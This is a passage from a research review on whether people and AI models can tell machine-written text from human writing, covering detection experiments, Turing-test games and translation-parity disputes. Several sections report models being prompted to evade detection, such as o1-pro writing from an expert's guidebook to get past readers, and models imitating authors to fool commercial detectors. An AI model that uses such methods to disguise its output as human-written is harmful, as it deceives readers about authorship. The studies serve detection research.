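It is unknown how far the skill carries over. GPT-4o generated all of the machine texts with one prompt, at a setting that makes it choose the most probable next word each time. Participants may have learned only GPT-4o's habits under those conditions, and the experiment did not test them on another model or retest them a month later. They were also mostly students and volunteers for language research, who may learn this skill faster than the average crowd worker.

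### Feedback that taught nothing

Immediate feedback did not improve accuracy in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with freelancers' profiles. The researchers told half of the participants after each of twelve ratings whether they had been right. This group was 51.2 per cent accurate, no better than the group without feedback.

The smaller number of trials cannot be the whole explanation. If these participants' odds of being right had started even and grown by 5 per cent per rating, as in the Czech experiment, their average accuracy over twelve ratings would have been about 57 per cent. The group made roughly 6,000 judgements, enough to detect a gain of that size easily.

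The material is a more likely reason. Jakesch and colleagues had adapted their model to more than 37,000 real profiles, and its word choice was fairly random, so its writing may have had few regular patterns to learn. The simple rule based on nonsense and repetition had shown that some patterns remained. But participants saw one profile at a time and had to work out from "right" or "wrong" which of its many features mattered. The Czech participants could directly compare a human and a machine text on the same topic, both labelled. They saw 34 labelled texts in total, compared with twelve in the profile experiment and three in Clark and colleagues' examples training.

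The boundary game of Dugan and colleagues is another case, with many more trials. It gave every player feedback after each round by revealing which sentences were human-written and which were machine-written. Players correctly chose the first machine-written sentence 23.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, and averaged 2.08 points per round, against 1.31 by chance.

The players came from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. Students in the first section earned fixed extra credit for playing for half an hour. Students in the second earned credit in proportion to their points and also received a guide to typical model errors, with annotated examples and common pitfalls. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the second section (a correlation of 0.53) but not in the first (−0.05).

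Both sections received the same feedback, so feedback alone was not enough to produce improvement. The second section also had a reason to care and an explanation of what to look for. The design doesn't separate the effects of these two additions from each other or from the effect of practice. Players in the second section completed an average of 148 rounds, compared with 46 in the first, according to the appendix by Dugan and colleagues. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, but the relation was slight, and diligent students may be more likely to read guides.

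The overall difference between the sections was also small, at 2.13 points per round against 1.97. Some players learned to exploit the scoring system instead of learning to recognize generated text. Late guesses scored more points on average than early ones, and players who called the whole passage human did not have to give a reason, so picking the last option every time was quick and scored fairly well. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical answers, which affected 61 of the 241 players. This filter would have missed players who used the trick less regularly, and they may account for part of the measured improvement. The game also used mostly GPT-2 and another model of similar size, whose mistakes were easier to learn than those of later models.

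The top tenth of players agreed with one another more than players did overall, with an alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.25. These values are not comparable with Clark and colleagues' because agreement was counted differently in the game.

### What the trainings changed

The experiments suggest that people can learn to judge authorship, but that a few minutes of training on a crowdsourcing site are too little to teach them reliably. The evidence is strongest for truthful feedback, because Milička and colleagues assigned it at random and kept everything else the same. It is less clear how much the amount of practice matters. The successful cases involved many more labelled texts than the three Clark and colleagues used, but no experiment varied only the number of texts, and practice without feedback had no effect.

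Raters' false beliefs about machine writing seem to matter as much as their lack of experience. The annotated examples, the guide and the labelled pairs could each show raters that their expectations were wrong. People can also lose these beliefs without training. The accurate annotators in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* learned from daily use of AI, and the researchers never told them which articles they had labelled incorrectly.

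All of this training relied on a record of who wrote each text, but quality judgements often have no such answer key. Trainers can create one for factual errors by planting a wrong dose in a medical answer, for example, and telling raters whether they caught it. The same works for arithmetic, quotations and dates. When raters judge which of two sound essays is better, the only answer key is usually someone else's preference. Feedback based on it teaches raters to reproduce that preference, so their agreement will rise whether or not the preference is well founded.

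The problem is worst when the two texts in a pair are nearly equal. If the gap between them is a tenth of σ and a trainer uses one rater's verdicts as the answer key, the feedback will be wrong for 47 per cent of the pairs.

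## Who can still recognise AI text, and by what signs?

A few people can reliably recognise AI text without being trained to. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer looked for such people using text from much stronger models than GPT-3. They found five whose majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

### Five frequent users of AI

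The articles were English non-fiction of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, to roughly the same length. Raters judged whether each article was written by a human or an AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and explained their decision in a paragraph. They spent five to seven minutes on each article and earned about $2 per article.

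GPT-4o wrote the machine articles among the first 60. Four raters who didn't use AI for writing labelled 56.7 per cent of these as machine-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human articles. Their d′ was about 0.1, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03. The five raters who often used AI for writing caught 92.7 per cent of the machine articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. Their average confidence was 4.39, not much higher than the first group's.

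The five experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles. One set used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another used GPT-4o articles that the model had paraphrased sentence by sentence. The last two used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released while the study was under way. For the final set, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it.

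| Share of machine articles caught | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro with guidebook | Human articles wrongly accused, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Rater 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| Rater 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Rater 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Rater 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
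| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

Individually, the experts were right about 91 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would get about two articles in 300 wrong, close to the one it actually got wrong. Voting helped the product-review raters of 2019 less. Their majority vote was right 73 per cent of the time, below the 79 per cent expected from independent errors, probably because many of them made the same mistakes.

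Rater 3, a copy-editor who used ChatGPT every day, caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles, but only 5 of the 30 from o1-pro and none of those written with the guidebook. This was mostly because the rater took informality as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro used contractions and slang. The rater mentioned formality in two thirds of the explanations for o1-pro's set and in none for the two sets before it, and received no feedback that could have corrected the mistake. Rater 2 had a milder problem with the Claude set, wrongly labelling 30 per cent of its human articles as AI-written. This rater had never used Claude and relied heavily on words typical of AI.

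Frequent use of AI for writing was not enough to make someone a good detector, although the paper's full title credits it for the skill. The first expert came from a pilot group of five people. The researchers then recruited ten more people who used AI often, had edited its output and had a professional background in writing or editing. They tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group. Five people passed, and four of them then scored at least 90 per cent on the full first set, which was the condition for being hired. With only ten people tested, the true share of experienced users who have the skill could be anywhere from about one in eight to three in four.

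The 92.7 per cent was also bound to be high, because raters counted as experts only if they did well on those same articles. The four later sets are a fairer test because their articles were new. Five people are enough to show that the skill exists, but not how common it is or how they acquired it.

### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53 per cent of explanations, with words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36 per cent, for instance the pattern "not only … but also" or lists of exactly three things. About a quarter mentioned grammar and punctuation, and slightly fewer mentioned a lack of originality. Quotations came up in 22 per cent, because people quoted in machine-written articles tended to speak alike, in the same style as the article itself.

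One expert noticed that models kept giving invented people the same names, and "Emily" or "Sarah" does appear in 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of the Claude ones. Others noticed that human reporters repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains".

The non-experts often looked at the same features as the experts but misread them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models overuse. They expected people to write more grammatically than AI, although the human articles had more small errors. They also took a neutral tone as evidence of AI, which led them to mistake many human authors for AI.

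Even the experts' clues were only probabilistic. When they mistook human writing for AI text, they cited vocabulary in 31 per cent of their explanations, typically because the author had used a word like "delve". Vocabulary also became less useful for detecting AI text once o1-pro had a guidebook with instructions to avoid the usual words. The share of correct verdicts on its articles that mentioned vocabulary fell from 57 to 42 per cent. The experts found other signs, such as a habit of giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof.", but they were less sure, and gave 15 per cent of their verdicts on that set the lowest confidence rating. A habit that helps identify AI text does not necessarily make an article worse.

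### Other languages and shorter texts

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested more experts on a wider range of text. Their 19 raters were students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on language technology and had experience with AI text. Each judged texts in their native language. Their average accuracy was 87.6 per cent over 8,778 examples in nine languages.

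In most of the examples, raters saw a pair of texts and knew that exactly one was human. The average accuracy of 87.6 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6 in this task, and an unbiased rater with that sensitivity would classify about 79 per cent of texts correctly when shown one at a time. Accuracy also varied widely, from 100 per cent on Russian news and one set of Arabic news to 50.7 per cent on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1 per cent on Arabic tweets. Tweets have little room for clues, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because they have seen so much of it in training. However, only one person judged each of these two low-scoring sets, so the results may partly reflect the individual raters.

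The strongest model was sometimes easier to recognise than a weaker one. One Italian rater identified all of the news articles by GPT-4o, but 88 per cent of those by a small model adapted to Italian.

The raters found that human texts contained more concrete details, such as names, dates and figures, and more cultural references. They also varied more in length, structure and emotion. The machine texts often had bullet points or leftover formatting symbols, and some switched to another language. A user can prompt the model to avoid several of these signs. When the raters wrote new prompts to reduce the differences they had noticed, accuracy fell on all 13 retested datasets, to an average of 72.5 per cent. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.85, roughly half the original figure, even though the raters now had more practice.

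The 4,600 ordinary readers who judged personal profiles for Jakesch and colleagues did much worse, with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* compares this result with those for frequent AI users and concludes that the ability to recognise AI text seems to depend on the reader. But the texts also differed. The experts read whole articles from models that had received only a prompt, while the ordinary readers saw a few sentences from models adapted to the task.

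Jakesch and colleagues also found that people took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither was significantly associated with who had written a profile. The researchers trained a program to predict these judgements and used it to select the machine-written profiles most likely to seem human. New participants rated these profiles as more human than the ones people had written. Like a few of the Czech participants who received no feedback, these readers perceived a difference but reversed the labels.

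### Language models as readers

In early 2025, the experts were better at this task than most programs. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o whether each article was machine-written, it identified 57 per cent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and 7 per cent of those written with the guidebook. Newer models do far better. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a single document and a simple prompt, with no web access, and asked who had written it. They compared the models' answers with those of Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for this purpose.

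On more than 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well overall. The researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on only 860 of the documents because of its cost. It detected 96.5 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts in that sample, again the same as Pangram, and wrongly flagged no human documents. One of the paper's authors works for the company that sells Pangram, but a tie with general-purpose models hardly favours the company.

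These scores are unlikely to be the result of the models having seen the stories in training. On 200 stories too new for them to have seen, accuracy was at most 3.4 per cent lower than on the older fiction. Texts of mixed origin were harder, and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose 81 per cent of the time when a model had rewritten or polished a person's work.

Desai and colleagues then asked AI models which laboratory's model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8 per cent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 35 per cent of those from eight other laboratories. GPT-6.1 Sol was right for 59 per cent of texts from the first three and almost none from the rest. Naming the exact model was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

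The explanations describe fairly consistent house styles. GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms. Claude models put spaces around dashes and end their stories quietly, and Gemini models use many adjectives and intensifiers. Some models from other laboratories write like one of these. The best judges mistook nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. This fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs.

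These results show that ordinary AI text still contains plenty of evidence about who wrote it, even when most readers see none. In the smaller sample, every model judged the same 860 documents, so the differences in their scores also show how much depends on the reader. When asked who wrote the prose, GPT-4o from 2024 averaged 55 per cent, GPT-5.2 from 2025 averaged 75, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94.

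### People and models on the same texts

Desai and colleagues did not test any human readers. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave people and models the same texts. They used short stories about situations such as deception or irony, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking. Judges saw one answer from a person and one from a model, and had to pick the machine's answer half the time and the person's the other half. All the answers were correct, so judges could not rely on mistakes in reasoning.

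About 1,900 people judged answers from GPT-4, and another 1,920 judged answers from GPT-5. Each person made one judgement. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers. The table gives each group's d′.

| Judge | GPT-4 pairs: find the machine | GPT-4 pairs: find the person | GPT-5 pairs: find the machine | GPT-5 pairs: find the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
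| The model itself | 0.79 | −1.11 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues left out the usual division by √2 for two-way choices, so these values are about 40 per cent higher than those for the Czech experiment with paired texts. People's results on GPT-5 correspond to roughly 65 per cent correct when they looked for the machine and 55 per cent when they looked for the person, while GPT-5's own results correspond to at least 85 per cent.

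People found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, and its answers were also more like human ones. The researchers measured this similarity with a simple statistical classifier that used only twelve features, including length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. It picked out the human answer 98.3 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5, a much smaller drop than in people's accuracy. Typing errors were among the most useful features for GPT-5, but a user can easily ask a model to add some.

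One reason for the fall is that readers kept relying on an outdated sign, length. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers had correctly learned to suspect the longer one. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer, but readers still gave length a lot of weight. Those who used chatbots at least a few times a week had stopped relying on length when they looked for the machine's answer, and they were better at finding it. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the machine's or the person's, which is why its score on the second task is negative.

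The wording of the question affected people's performance too. They did clearly better when asked to find the machine's answer than when asked to find the person's, even though the two tasks are logically the same. There are only two answers, so picking one identifies the other.

### Why indistinguishability needs an observer

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a reader might score no better than chance. The texts may contain no information about their source, so that no reader could do better, or they may contain information that this reader misses.

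A little mathematics shows how far a test can separate the two. Let T be the total variation distance between human and machine texts of some kind. It is 0 if the two sources produce every possible text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. The best possible reader of single texts, when human and machine are equally common, is right with probability (1 + T)/2. For any actual reader,

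hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ T

Each test of a reader therefore gives a minimum for T, apart from sampling error, but no maximum. The non-experts who read GPT-4o's articles had rates of about 57 and 52 per cent, so T is at least 0.05. The experts' rates on the same articles were 93 and 4 per cent, so T is at least 0.89. A reader who does no better than chance can't show that T is 0, because a better reader might still tell the texts apart.

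Whether readers can tell AI text from human text therefore depends on the kind of text, who is reading it, and under what conditions. A claim such as "GPT-3's stories are indistinguishable from human ones" is incomplete without specifying the readers and conditions. In one experiment that Ramos reviews, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, while those who did not know scored 52 per cent. The experiment had only 21 participants, but it suggests that capable readers may miss the signs because nothing prompts them to look.

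Detectors that catch nearly all ordinary AI text are less reliable when someone has tried to disguise it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imitate particular authors. According to The Decoder, a news site, three commercial detectors missed at most 0.7 per cent of the models' ordinary text, but far more once the models had five samples of an author's writing to copy.

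### How little is known about current models

Few experiments have tested whether people can recognise text from current models. The strongest recent one, by Zhao and colleagues, used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. No published experiment appears to have tested people on text from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4.

Other papers from 2026 used still older models. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports scores near the midpoint between "human" and "machine" for news text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The newest model in *Can Humans Tell?* was also GPT-4o, and about 98 per cent of the texts in that study were machine-written. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 were of human writing. With so few, the test could easily fail to detect a d′ of 0.3, which is about how much Clark and colleagues' workers improved from three practice examples.

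Reviews can also obscure the results of skilled readers. Only 2 of the 24 results for text in Ramos's review are clearly above chance, but Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each had read. Two people recognised AI-written application statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, yet their result does not count as clearly above chance because the interval for a sample of two starts at about 33 per cent.

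We therefore don't know whether the five experts would still succeed today. Claude Fable 5.2's success at naming laboratories suggests that current models have habits a person could learn to recognise. But Rater 3's judgments went from near-perfect to useless when a single new model came out, and the same may since have happened to people who learned the signs from GPT-4o.

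## Does indistinguishable from human writing mean equally good?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged who had written a text, which doesn't show how good the text was. Indistinguishability means a given group of raters, in a given task, identifies the source no better than chance. Two sources have quality parity when their texts are equally good by a stated standard.

If the total variation distance T between human and machine text were 0, the machine text would have to be equally good. But chance-level scores from human raters don't show that T is 0, so they are weak evidence about quality. A model can also write as well as people do in a style that everyone recognises, so equally good text isn't necessarily indistinguishable.

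### Four combinations

Short, routine text, such as a message confirming a dental appointment, is the clearest case of AI writing that is both indistinguishable from human writing and equally good, because a person and a model will write nearly the same sentence. Longer texts at best come close to being both. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of messages for people trying to lose weight, participants judged 50 per cent of the AI messages and 62.5 per cent of the human ones to be human-written, a d′ of about 0.3. They rated 82 per cent of the AI messages and 88 per cent of the human ones as at least somewhat helpful.

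Fluent text can also be worse than human writing without looking worse. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, quote a machine-translated news sentence about the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in Hong Kong. A reader who sees only that sentence has little reason to object. But the event was the Ullambana festival, which the system had named correctly one sentence earlier. The system also dated the festival to July, although the Chinese sentence gives no month.

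AI text can be recognisable and still be better than human text. Suppose a tenant asks how to respond to an eviction notice. A volunteer's hurried reply gives the wrong deadline, while a chatbot's reply, full of headings and stock phrases, gives the right one. GPT-4o's Czech texts are a real example if readability is the only standard. Participants usually found them easier to read than the human texts, but those who received feedback could often tell which text was human.

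The deliberately bad control model in the GPT-3 news test was both recognisable as AI and worse. The same may be true of some recent books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that several reviewers of the same book sometimes pointed independently to concrete evidence of AI use, such as chatbot replies left in the text. Critical reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did, but this is weaker evidence because some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean generic writing.

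### Poems that readers misjudged and preferred

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery studied how people judge a poem's authorship and its quality. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 participants each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time.

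With about 16,000 answers, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point if the answers were independent. Readers were therefore wrong slightly but reliably more often than chance, so they responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities, such as rhythm, beauty and originality. A third were told that a person had written the poems, a third were told that an AI had, and a third were told nothing. Those who believed the author was human gave higher ratings, regardless of who wrote the poem. Those told nothing rated the AI poems higher on average.

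Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. This would also explain how participants judged authorship. If readers assume that people write better poems, and like the poems they understand, they will attribute the simple ones to people. The poem that participants most often mistook for AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", and one participant complained that it made no sense.

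Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, agrees with Porter and Machery about why readers preferred the AI poems, but rejects the claim that the poems are indistinguishable from human ones. He tells them apart with a simple rule that labels a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88 per cent of the poems from each source (a d′ of about 2.35). Davis devised it after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classified 85 per cent of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse.

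Davis thinks the real Whitman poem he quotes is incomparably better than its imitation, and that this is close to an objective truth. But he accepts that preferring the cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. About 90 per cent of participants read poems a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all.

Casual readers therefore did not recognise the poems as AI-written and enjoyed them more, while Davis found them recognisable and worse. Experts and ordinary readers can disagree about fiction in a similar way. Anyone claiming that AI writing is as good as human writing has to say by whose standard, just as anyone claiming that the two are indistinguishable has to say to which readers.

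### A model that repeats itself

Davis noticed another weakness that only shows across several poems, since a person could have made the same choices in any one of them. All five imitations of Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape", and four of the five imitations of Whitman use a line length found nowhere else in the collection.

Tatsunori Hashimoto, Hugh Zhang and Percy Liang pointed out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) that raters who judge texts one at a time can assess quality but can't detect a lack of variety. A model that copied sentences from its training data would pass the raters' test.

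Suppose people write 1,000 different stories, all equally often, and a model always writes the same one. A rater who reads the model's story once sees a normal human story and has no reason to mark it down. Yet T is 0.999, because the two sources overlap by only one part in a thousand. Someone who asks the model for ten stories will notice the problem, because all ten will be the same.

Hashimoto and colleagues' solution combines two numbers for each text: how typical of human writing raters find it, and the probability the model assigns it. A classifier uses both to predict whether a human or the model wrote the text, and the final score is twice its error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right. For an ideal classifier, the score equals 1 − T. People give the repeated story a normal rating, but the model assigns it a probability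 of 1, which reveals the repetition.

In their experiments on summaries and casual dialogue, making a model favour its more probable words improved the quality raters perceived but lowered the combined score, because the output became less varied. Raters in pairwise comparisons also can't detect this loss of variety when they see only one output from each model, because they can't tell whether a model would give nearly the same answer to the next hundred prompts.

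### Chosen as human more often than people

A model can also be better than people at seeming human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analyzed 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies.

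Some models received only a brief instruction to seem human. Others were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, wrote very short messages and knew little about the world. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control.

| AI system | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
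| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed the test in the usual sense, because interrogators could not reliably identify the person. But they judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73 per cent of the time, and the figure would have been about half if its conversations had been statistically the same as people's. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73 per cent of the time. In signal detection terms, d′ was about −0.9, as far from zero as for the product-review raters of 2019, whose d′ was positive.

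LLaMa's 56 per cent, which looks closer to true indistinguishability, is an average of two quite different results. Prolific participants chose LLaMa significantly more often than the real person, while students chose it slightly less often.

An earlier experiment shows why 50 per cent is not always the right benchmark for guessing. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each interrogator talked to only one partner, so the benchmark is how often they judged real people to be human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.34, so despite the paper's title, interrogators seem to have had some ability to tell GPT-4 from a person.

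Seeming human in these conversations was also different from being useful. GPT-4.5 succeeded by giving terse replies and showing little knowledge, which would be faults in an assistant. One of the more reliable reasons interrogators gave when they correctly identified the person was that the person did not know something an AI would.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge the statistical difficulty that passing the test depends on a null result, meaning a failure to find a difference. Interrogators who guessed at random would let any machine pass. These interrogators usually recognised ELIZA, so they were not guessing at random. However, this only shows that they could detect a large difference, and they might have missed a small one.

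### The dispute over translation

The same difficulty was central to a dispute about the quality of machine translation. In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had bilingual crowd workers read a Chinese sentence and one English translation, then rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, each based on at least 1,827 ratings.

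The difference was not statistically significant, which was the paper's definition of human parity. The paper warned that parity did not rule out errors and might not extend to other kinds of text or other languages.

Two research teams soon re-examined the same translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judging sentences in isolation hid the system's mistakes. They had professional translators compare the human and machine versions without knowing which was which. One group of translators also saw the Chinese and judged adequacy, or how well each version conveyed the meaning, while the other saw only the English and judged fluency. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles.

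| Judgement | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Human share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Fluency, sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Even the professionals showed no significant preference when they judged the adequacy of single sentences, much like Microsoft's crowd workers. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human translation, partly because it was more consistent. In an article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the system gave it three different names, one of which attributed it to Twitter. The professionals also preferred the human English for its fluency, even in single sentences. The original test missed this because it only asked about meaning.

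Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a problem with the test material. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They clearly preferred the human translation when the text was originally written in Chinese, but showed no significant preference when it was originally written in English. Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings and found that these also significantly favoured the human translations of the originally Chinese sentences.

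The choice of raters also mattered. On text originally written in Chinese, the professionals saw a gap between the human and Microsoft translations nearly three times as large as the researchers did, and only the professionals' gap was statistically significant. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.25 between the professionals and 0.13 among the researchers. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because it included only two professionals, but it is consistent with the other results.

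An error count supports the professionals' preference. A bilingual co-author of Läubli and colleagues' 2020 paper checked 150 sentences in context without knowing who had translated them. The co-author found errors in 81 sentences of the professional translation Microsoft had used, 118 of the machine translation, and 103 of a second professional translation, which its vendor had revised heavily for fluency. On whole articles, raters found no significant difference in adequacy between this second translation and the machine's. So whether a system reaches "human parity" also depends on which human translation it is compared with.

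### Why a missing difference is not parity

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the two sources may be equal, or the experiment may have been too small or noisy to detect a difference. If parity is defined as "no significant difference", weaker experiments are therefore more likely to find parity when the sources actually differ.

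Microsoft's team also tested English that people had produced by correcting Google Translate's output. In two rounds of about 600 ratings per translation, the corrected version was not significantly different from the professional translation, so it had reached parity by the paper's definition. When the team pooled three rounds on the same sentences, the larger number of ratings showed that the corrected version was significantly worse.

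An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They assume the true difference is at least that large, and claim equivalence only if the data contradict this in both directions.

Suppose the margin is five percentage points, so the two translations count as equivalent if raters prefer the human one between 45 and 55 per cent of the time. Showing equivalence then takes two tests, one to rule out 45 per cent or less and one to rule out 55 per cent or more. With the usual 5 per cent error rate for each, both tests succeed if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55. The first two rows below use the adequacy judgements of Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, excluding ties, and the last two use invented data. The intervals are calculated as if the judgements were independent.

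| Judgements that favour the human text | Share | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 of 189 (sentences) | 45.5% | 39.5–51.5% | No | Not shown |
| 104 of 178 (whole articles) | 58.4% | 52.4–64.5% | Yes | Not shown |
| 490 of 1,000 | 49% | 46.4–51.6% | No | Yes |
| 4,900 of 10,000 | 49% | 48.2–49.8% | Yes | Yes |

The sentence judgements show neither a difference nor parity. Even a margin of ten points would not be enough to show parity, because the interval starts just below 40 per cent. The experiment in the last row is large enough to detect a difference of one point, but the chosen margin treats that difference as negligible.

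An equivalence test can wrongly show that two texts are equally good, especially when raters are losing the ability to tell texts apart. Raters who guess at random will favour each text about half the time, so with enough judgements the test will show that any two texts are equivalent. Very noisy raters cause the same problem, because when the quality gap is a tenth of σ, Thurstone's model predicts that they will prefer the better text 53 per cent of the time, which also falls within the margin. An equivalence test therefore needs evidence that the same raters can detect differences that matter, for example by catching realistic errors planted in some texts. A scrambled sentence is too easy, because raters who catch it may still miss a wrong name.

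### Parity claims in translation today

Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2018, and the evidence for parity is now stronger for ordinary text in widely used languages. The annual Conference on Machine Translation has annotators mark and grade the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared the results across years and found that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. It ranked eighth of 15 in English to Spanish and second of 15 in Japanese to Chinese, while the two human translations in English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

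These results show that the best systems outscored the particular human translations the organisers had obtained, which were sometimes poor. In the nine sets that Kim and colleagues examined, 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated segments contained at least one marked error. The results also depend on how errors are marked: in the conference's broader 2024 evaluation, which used a simpler method, the human translation was in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation (2026)* finds that agreement between human annotators varies widely by language pair, type of text and marking scheme, and is often low. Small differences in rank are therefore uncertain.

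Results are very different on difficult text. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most leading models mistranslated, each with one or more rules describing the mistake to check for. For the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for a female nurse, although the record shows that the nurses are men. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules on about 40 per cent of the 911 examples chosen for evaluation.

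Contributors chose examples that were hard for models, so the collection doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary text. It does show how much raters can miss. Twenty-two people fluent in both languages scored the translations for a sample of 317 examples twice, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translation | Average score without rules | Average score with rules |
|---|---|---|
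| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |

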